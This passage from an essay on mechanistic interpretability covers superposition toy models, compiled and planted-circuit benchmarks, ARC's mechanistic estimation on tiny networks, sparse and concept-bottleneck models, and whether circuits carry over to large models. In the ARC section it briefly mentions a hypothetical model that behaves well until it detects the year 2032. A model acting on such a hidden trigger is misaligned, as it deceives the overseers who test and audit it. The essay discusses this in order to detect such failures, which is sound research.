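A network can store two features in a single dimension by representing one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.7, the hidden value $h$ is 0.7. Multiplying $h$ by $+1$ and $-1$ gives 0.7 and −0.7, ReLU sets the negative number to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are present at 0.7, they cancel and the network loses both. How well this works therefore depends on how often the features occur together. If each is independently absent 90 per cent of the time, exactly one is present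 in 18 per cent of inputs and both in only 1 per cent.

The trained networks followed this logic. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each feature leaks into its two nearest neighbours at about 0.31 of its strength, and a negative offset can filter out much of the leak. The arrangements changed abruptly, like a phase change in physics. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) continues this work with features of equal importance, and distinguishes networks that store only some of the extra features from those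 that store them all.

The experiment proved that superposition can occur in a neural network trained in an ordinary way, and it linked superposition to how rare the features are. This fits an observation about InceptionV1, a standard network. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are more common in its later layers, where features such as a floppy ear are rarer than the edges detected near the input. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to real models, but they were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would.

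"Toy Models of Superposition" also discusses ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train models without it, though these would probably perform much worse. Or researchers could search an already trained model's activations for more feature directions than it has neurons, a known type of problem called sparse coding. The two approaches can also be combined. For a very large language model, the search would start from a table of roughly millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and it might have to find a thousand or more times as many features as there are neurons.

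Researchers now carry out this search with sparse autoencoders. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) write that the superposition hypothesis inspired these tools, which they call the most popular way to extract features. This is probably the best example of work on a toy network changing how people study large ones. But the toy model didn't guarantee that sparse autoencoders would be useful, and Google DeepMind later found their results disappointing in several practical tests. The toy model is still useful for checking new tools. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used it to validate a way of measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders.

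### Networks with planted answers

Researchers had to discover the addition network's algorithm, so they could still have been wrong about it. In *Tracr*, by contrast, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew the algorithm before anyone applied an interpretability method.

One of their programs computes, at every position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

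1. It draws the program as a graph of operations. Here one operation marks each x with a 1, and another averages the marks up to the current position.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP block, and one that moves information between tokens becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each result is ready before a later block needs it.
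5. It reserves separate dimensions for every variable in the state that passes from layer to layer. This program needs 14, of which 12 hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the running fraction.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

If a method then identifies some other part of the network as computing the fraction, the method is wrong. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn the weights back into programs. It recovered more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. Olah wanted to translate weights into readable code for auditing, but here a compiler had written the weights in a very regular form.

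Unlike trained weights, compiled weights are mostly zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The program that counts x's still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal states no longer matched the original. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiler had used a separate slot for each possible position. Compression had made the network more realistic, but the researchers could no longer be sure that the original program described how it worked.

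To get a network with realistic weights and a reliable record of how it computes its output, Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer by ordinary gradient descent but assign each step of a known program to a particular part of it. During training they use activation patching, which replaces one internal value with the value it would have had on another input. They patch a step in the program and the matching part of the transformer, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. An earlier version of the technique used only this penalty, so parts of the network with no assigned step could still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore patch those parts too and penalise any change in the output. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 of these networks, most of which took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card.

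InterpBench can help settle which of two methods is better. It compares five methods that search for circuits automatically, using 16 of the networks. One of these methods, Automatic Circuit Discovery, removes connections one by one and keeps those that affect the output. It clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing, although earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand had been much less clear. A faster method that estimates the effects from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with Automatic Circuit Discovery.

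A high score means that a method can find one known circuit in a network that does little else. Each network in InterpBench performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them. A language model has a huge number of circuits that may share neurons, which could be what makes it hard to explain. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own compiled networks and advised treating results on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

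The usual argument for small networks is that they set a minimum bar. A method that can't find the only circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one among thousands in a language model. This is right for most methods, but Lindner and colleagues noted a possible exception: some methods may depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. For example, a sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition, and a network compiled with Tracr has none. Failure on a planted network therefore counts heavily against a method only if the network contains the kind of structure the method is meant to find. Model organisms can be much larger, but their known answers cover only the behaviour that researchers planted.

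### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants an explanation to predict how well the network performs, by a calculation from the weights. It does not consider a plausible algorithm or a successful replacement sufficient. ARC calls the calculated prediction a mechanistic estimate. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting its mistakes.

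Sampling takes little compute, but it can't reliably detect very rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A failure that is rare in testing can become common after release, and ARC hopes to find such failures in advance by calculating from the model's weights. Hilton's team has tested methods for estimating such small probabilities on language models with one to four layers.

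According to *ARC progress update* (2025), ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around the goal of beating random sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some method of mechanistic estimation does at least as well as sampling for any given amount of compute, if it is given suitable hints about the network. ARC works from the worst case, so it wants methods that would succeed on any network.

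In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, most of which nobody fully understands. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The simplest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC wrote an ideal version by hand, using two neurons. One ends up holding the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and the other holds the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, and the output weights turn this into "second position". The trained network does nearly the same thing but makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. From its weights, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed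 tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

ARC also has a test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is $2^{11}$. The explanation of the 10-parameter network totals about 40 bits, and ARC considers it complete because training plausibly had to do about that much selecting to find the weights. The test rules out explanations that just go through every case, since the number of cases grows exponentially in deeper networks.

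The next network has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. ARC believes it more or less understands this one too. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others track the largest number with one input left out. ARC had not explained the other 11, most of which are more densely connected. ARC used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but it could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-made ones. It also could not calculate the 95.3 per cent figure as efficiently as sampling, which gets within about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 runs. ARC has published this as an open challenge.

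ARC concludes that people should work on small networks for longer. It thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers explaining AlgZoo's networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

Someone who prefers Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach could read the same result as a reason to give up on complete understanding. The ARC researchers could see all 432 weights and run the network as often as they liked, and they still got stuck. Size alone can't be why they got stuck, because the network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters and Nanda and colleagues found its algorithm. But Nanda and colleagues were not trying to meet ARC's standard, and their network had learned something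 mathematicians could recognise. Both readings seem reasonable to me only up to a point, because the result is strong evidence that complete explanations are hard but little evidence about whether partial ones are useful.

ARC has had more success with wide networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates properties of a network's behaviour directly from its weights and improves on sampling. But a random network lacks the learned structure that makes the 432-parameter network difficult. ARC also doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its programme, because it wants an algorithm to find the explanations and people may not be able to read them. Unreadable explanations would not meet Olah's first condition.

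Christiano estimated the research programme's chances in *Returning to ARC* (2026), when he returned to lead ARC. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is at most a little harder than training the network, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

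## The case for building networks that are easier to understand

ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Its training had not encouraged it to be explainable, since ordinary training rewards a network for good answers however it computes them. Some researchers therefore propose changing the networks instead of the methods. If developers could train models that are easier to understand and just as good, those models could become the new standard, and methods that work on them would meet Olah's requirement.

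Olah said in 2021 that a network engineered to be interpretable would count as a milestone towards full understanding, provided it was "equally performant and easy to train". If the interpretable network gives worse answers or costs ten times as much to train, companies will keep deploying standard networks, and auditors will still have to explain those. Olah also warned that a network built from simpler operations isn't necessarily simpler as a whole, because most of the complexity comes from combining so many operations.

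### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often accept an opaque model and gain no accuracy from it. For any dataset, consider all the models whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one:

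$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $f^*$ is the most accurate model. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Real data are limited and noisy, so the set is often large. Rudin argued that a large and varied set probably includes at least one model simple enough for people to understand.

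One of Rudin's main examples was COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, was about as accurate on data from Florida.

Rudin also objected to explaining opaque models after the fact. If a simple explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the person relying on it may not know which ones. Rudin suggested a rule for some high-stakes decisions against deploying an opaque model where an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

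The argument is strongest where the inputs already mean something to people, as a person's age does, and weaker for inputs like single pixels, which mean very little on their own. A language model also has to store an enormous number of facts, so a list of three rules can't do its job, even if many equally good models exist. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible for neural networks: among networks that perform equally well, some may be organised in a way that people can follow. Getting training to find one of those networks is difficult.

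*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, argues that post-hoc methods explain a model that was never trained to make the explanation valid. For instance, a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model may not use. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can produce different features for the same model. Researchers often measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank, but if the model never saw a blank in training, its reaction may be a poor measure of the word's importance.

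Guide Labs also uses the Rashomon set to argue that an explanation of one model may be wrong about an equally accurate model from the same training process. This is a good reason to repeat an audit after retraining, but a weak reason to distrust an audit of the model the developer will release.

The lack of a guarantee is a more serious problem, but the structure may still be there. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to build its curve detectors in an orderly way, or the modular addition network to use sines and cosines, yet researchers found readable algorithms in both. The case for changing the networks therefore depends on how much more readable they become and what is lost in exchange.

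### Two designs for ImageNet

BagNet, an image classifier that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, provides an early measure of that tradeoff. It is a modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that computes class scores for each small patch of an image separately and then averages them. A heatmap of the patch scores therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Class activation mapping uses the same kind of sum, but in an ordinary network each position in the final layer can depend on much of the image.

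With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet had the right category among its top five answers for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did about as well as AlexNet, which was seven years old by then. A classifier can therefore do surprisingly well without using information about how the parts of an object fit together, although restricting it to 33-pixel patches raised the error rate from about 7 to about 12 per cent. The deep network that scores each patch is no easier to understand than any other deep network.

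Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele proposed B-cos networks in 2022. These change the basic operation of the network. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit fixes the length of its weight vector at 1 and shrinks the sum when the input points in a different direction from the weights:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; \hat{w}^\top x$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $B$ sets the strength of the effect. If $B$ is 2 and the input lies at 60 degrees to the weights, the cosine is 0.5 and the unit gives half its usual output. A unit can respond strongly only when its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights to match patterns in the pictures. For any one picture, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels, and researchers can display those weights as an image.

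A later B-cos version of ResNet-50 gets about 76 per cent of ImageNet images right with its first answer, almost the same as the ordinary version, so it nearly meets Olah's condition on performance. But the weights in the sum are different for every picture, and the sum doesn't show how the network arrived at them, so B-cos networks fail Olah's first condition for the same reason Grad-CAM does.

### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

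Olah asked in 2021 whether sparser activations or sparser weights would give networks fewer neurons with several unrelated meanings. In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried a version of the first idea by giving a transformer a new activation function, the Softmax Linear Unit. This made more of its neurons easy to interpret, with little or no loss in performance. But they also found signs that the change had made other features even harder to find.

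Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried sparser weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. This project is behind Gao's hope of going from a readable GPT-1 to a readable GPT-2. Their models are similar to GPT-2 in design but were trained only on Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and keep fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

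The limit discourages superposition because a neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of places or collect information from hundreds of others. The program also sets about three in four activations to zero, which is a much milder restriction than the limit on connections.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. They usually required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit,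 the sparse model did the task badly, so the circuit was also necessary.

One task is to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The model does this in two steps:

1. An early MLP layer computes two numbers from the token containing the opening mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. Another identifies the kind, and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
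2. A later attention head copies the second number to the end of the text. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. Here the key is the first neuron's output, so the head finds the opening mark. The value is the second neuron's output. If it is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

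The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so a person can check all of it on a single page. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a module reads from or writes to the running state that passes through the network. An edge is one nonzero weight.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and a later attention head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, one bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model could mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unfamiliar failure is a harder test than describing behaviour that researchers have already seen.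 The result for dense models also suggests that some of what researchers learn from sparse models may apply to dense ones.

These examples are favourable, however. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They also started with a task and searched for the part of the network that performed it, whereas an auditor looking for unknown dangers has no task to start from. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, so someone might find the circuit just by following connections. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

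### Why sparse models are expensive

Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They need more because graphics chips get most of their speed from circuits called tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a tensor core spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero. A program can skip the zeros only by using the slower part of the chip.

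Some chips can run faster when at least two weights in every group of four are zero, but at most twice as fast. A chip designed for scattered nonzero weights would need extra wiring to carry each weight from memory to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. During training, the program also still calculates an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to decide which weights to keep.

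Better software and training methods could reduce the penalty. For example, many neurons in the current models never activate, which wastes compute. But Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. Even at the low end of the range, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost $10 billion.

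Weight-sparse transformers are also limited in size. If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing more of them to be nonzero makes the model more capable but harder to read. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed makes the model both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models interpretable. Weight-sparse transformers therefore clearly fail Olah's test. The researchers propose using them mainly for research, by building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 from which people could learn what to look for in dense models.

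### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model and connect it to the dense one with "bridges". Before each attention and MLP module, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training penalises inaccurate conversions. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

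If the two models end up working the same way, researchers can find a circuit in the sparse model and use it to explain the dense one. Replacement models for tracing circuits in large language models have a similar purpose. This use of sparse training leaves the dense model unchanged, so it could satisfy even a strict reading of Olah's requirement.

The evidence so far comes from two tasks on one dense model with four layers. In the first, the researchers gave the model text that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of mark to "single", and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. The second task was to predict a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". A similar change also made the wrong answer more likely, but the effect was smaller.

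Steering vectors can also change a model's output without explaining it. So these experiments show that the bridges connect related signals, but not that the two models compute their answers in the same way. A bridged sparse model that covered everything a frontier system does would take far too much compute to train. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

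### Explaining one weight at a time

A follow-up by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a sparse model people can understand without choosing a task first. It sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and looked for a short description of when each one matters. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training, sparse features and sparse attention among the ways to build interpretability into a model. Weight-sparse training has the particular advantage of leaving few weights to explain.

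They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 small programs, each of which tries to say where the weight matters. One might be "this token is a number between 200 and 210". To score a program $f$, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applied:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}$$

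Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the model's normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is its loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is its loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the predicted places lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. The researchers also tested the reverse, restoring the weight everywhere else, which should barely lower the loss. A description passed if it recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect, the reverse recovered no more than 25 per cent, and the program applied to no more than half of the text. It also had to hold up on ten samples of text not used to write it.

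By this standard, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. However, the two models were trained on different kinds of text, and code may be easier to describe. Another researcher, Drori, made a fairer comparison possible by training a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture on simple stories. The figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Drori's sparse model kept a dense output layer and lost less performance than fully sparse models do.

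Sparse training seems to make a real difference, but even in OpenAI's model about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the test. Among the weights with the largest effects, about three quarters failed. Some of the weights that failed may do something clear that takes more than one short description. But passing shows fairly little, because someone can know when a weight matters without knowing what it contributes to the computation.

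### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs found a less demanding approach, which leaves most of the transformer alone and changes the step just before the output. In August 2026 it described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling is a diffusion model, so it fills in blocks of hidden tokens instead of generating text strictly from left to right. Its design draws on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. Such a classifier might first predict a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then use only those predictions to identify the species.

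In an ordinary transformer, the final state $h$ goes straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a sum over labelled concepts. Each concept has a fixed direction $K_i$, and $k_i$ is the model's estimate of how strongly the concept is present. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over concepts that the model develops by itself and nobody has labelled. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two leave out. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

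$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $W_y$ is the output layer's list of weights for $y$. Suppose the word "goal" gets 3 points from the concept of football, 1 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Its score is 4.5, and removing football at this layer lowers it to exactly 1.5. A probe or a sparse autoencoder can't guarantee this, because the original model doesn't compute its answer from either.

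Guide Labs created Steerling's 33,732 labelled concepts by having a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouping the roughly 500 million resulting tags. A smaller model then used these concepts to label the training text, which contained about 11 billion passages. During training, Steerling had to predict the labels as well as the hidden tokens. Further penalties trained the unlabelled part to reproduce what the labelled part missed, without repeating what the labelled part already contained.

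People can usually make sense of the labels. Nine annotators saw only the words most closely associated with each concept in a sample. They judged that 55 per cent of these word lists formed a recognisable concept and that 17 per cent were incoherent. In a blind comparison, people rated the automatically generated names slightly higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). This tested only the labels, so it gives little evidence about whether Steerling uses a concept as its name suggests.

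### How much performance the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer imposes a small, fixed penalty across three orders of magnitude of compute. They trained small left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the layer. With ten times as much compute, the loss of the left-to-right models fell by about 13 per cent without the layer and 15 per cent with it. The layer's share of the parameters also shrinks as models grow, from about 89 per cent when the rest of the network has 10 million parameters to 4 per cent in Steerling.

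The direct comparison covers less than three orders of magnitude of compute, because the full range includes Steerling itself, which has no counterpart without a concept layer. Compute varied by a factor of about 17 among the models without the layer and about 31 among those with it. Madsen and colleagues also point out that the faster improvement is partly an artefact, because the huge concept layer holds back the smallest models and makes later progress look steeper. Extending the two trends would eventually put the models with the concept layer ahead, which is hard to believe. The results are good evidence against a loss in performance that grows quickly with size, but they don't establish how large the loss is at 8 billion parameters. Training an ordinary model of that size on the same data would measure it directly.

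Guide Labs instead compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, roughly a tenth below the other models' mean of about 58 per cent. Their averages ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent. The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions. Steerling then averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of five similar models.

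The concept layer may not be responsible for these gaps. Steerling was trained with less compute, and Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to the layer. The training text contained too little mathematics and code, and a schedule that hid too many tokens damaged the model's general knowledge until later training repaired it. The benchmarks therefore show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much, if at all, the layer lowered its scores.

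### What the concept layer leaves unexplained

Steerling has about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, three times as many as labelled ones. Researchers have to work out what each unlabelled concept means after training, much as they do with features from a sparse autoencoder. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction goes through the concept layer by adding the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled contributions and dividing by the total including the remainder. The base model scores 0.876, but because the measure counts both kinds of concept together, a model could get that score whether it relied mostly on labelled concepts or hardly used them.

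The measure also doesn't account for contributions that cancel. If labelled concepts add 5 points to a word's score, unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concept layer gets 10/11, or 0.91, even though the remainder accounts for the entire final score. Guide Labs considered removing the remainder, but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

Labelled concepts can also carry hidden information, which Madsen and colleagues call leakage. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The calculation of the concept's contribution would still be correct, but the label would mislead someone looking for bias. Madsen and colleagues designed their training method to limit leakage, partly by feeding the correct labels into the output layer for some of the training.

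The larger gap is that the concept layer doesn't explain how Steerling determines which concepts should be active. That happens in a transformer that contains about 96 per cent of the model's parameters. If Steerling gave dangerous medical advice, the concept layer might show that "medicine" and "dosage" had raised the scores of certain words. It wouldn't show whether the model had misread the question, remembered a false fact or done something more worrying. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They promise correct answers to certain questions about an output, but don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

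An early test of steering shows that the concept layer can be only loosely connected to the layers before it. The researchers added a concept's direction to the state in earlier layers, which should have made the model write about that concept. For about a third of the concepts, the concept layer never responded, however large the addition. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond, and steering improved. Evidently, a direction can have a clear meaning at the output without having had that meaning in earlier layers.

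In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had seen no evidence that techniques for training interpretable models would become efficient enough for frontier systems. Gao and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about weight-sparse transformers a month earlier, and the 2026 study of individual weights didn't make training more efficient. Steerling is the best evidence against the team's view, since adding one concept layer to a large model probably takes little extra compute, largely because the transformer underneath stays almost unchanged. The team's pessimism still looks right for methods that try to make the whole computation readable, but a frontier developer could plausibly afford to label the last step of the computation.

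## Whether findings from small networks hold in large ones

Labelling the last step of a large model's computation leaves the rest unexplained. Researchers have explained parts of much smaller networks in detail, and that work could apply to large networks in two ways. The findings may hold because the large network contains the same features or circuits. Or only the method may work, in which case researchers can repeat the analysis on the large network but get a different answer.

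If findings carry over, someone who has explained a circuit in a small model knows what to look for in a large one. If only the methods carry over, every new model needs its own analysis. Sparse autoencoders, for example, worked on a one-layer model and later on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but they could have worked on both even if the two models had few features in common.

Universality is the recurrence of features and circuits across networks. In a 2020 article quoted in Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Olah and several colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". So the less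 universal circuits are, the stronger the case for working directly on the networks people use.

The early evidence came from vision, where researchers found InceptionV1's curve detectors in other models too. In 2021, Olah suggested that auditors might eventually analyse only the differences between a small model and its larger successor, much as programmers review only the lines that have changed. But he was especially interested in features found only in large or sophisticated models, which studying small ones would not reveal.

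### Induction heads

The best example of a finding that carried over is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowal" and later says "Marta" again. If each name is one token, the model can predict "Kowal" as follows:

1. An attention head in an early layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The state at "Kowal" now records that the previous token was "Marta".
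2. When the model reaches the second "Marta", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions whose previous token was "Marta". Its query matches the key at "Kowal".
3. The induction head copies "Kowal" and raises its score as the next token.

An induction head can complete a repeated name even if that name never occurred in training. This takes at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

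Anthropic researchers described the induction head circuit in 2021 in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for it in models of up to 13 billion parameters and found heads that behaved the same way. The heads formed abruptly early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

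Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models, where removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but only correlational for larger models, where, for example, the heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. The existence of induction heads in large models is therefore much better established than their importance there, which Trott notes is still disputed.

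Induction heads are also an unusually favourable case for carrying findings from small networks to large ones. As Trott points out, their function is closely tied to tokens, which every language model processes, and to predicting the next one. Almost any language model benefits from noticing repetition, but there is less reason to expect two models to develop the same circuit for giving medical advice.

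### The circuit for indirect objects

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues tried to bridge the gap between complete explanations of tiny models and vague accounts of large ones. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that people had used, performs a simple grammatical task. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

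"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary". Induction heads, which were first found in a two-layer network, are among the heads that detect the repetition in this larger model.

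The circuit alone preserved 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one. But when the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads that had contributed little before made up for much of the loss.

A task may not have a single circuit, even within one model. A later study, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. It measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, would score 60/140, or 0.43. Average overlaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. For some variants of the indirect-object task in GPT-2, neither circuit worked properly on the other's sentences. So if circuits differ between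 two models, the choice of test sentences may be part of the reason.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the usual methods still work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

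They could not have studied this in the smaller models of the Chinchilla family, because those models could not do it:

| Parameters | Accuracy by answer letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

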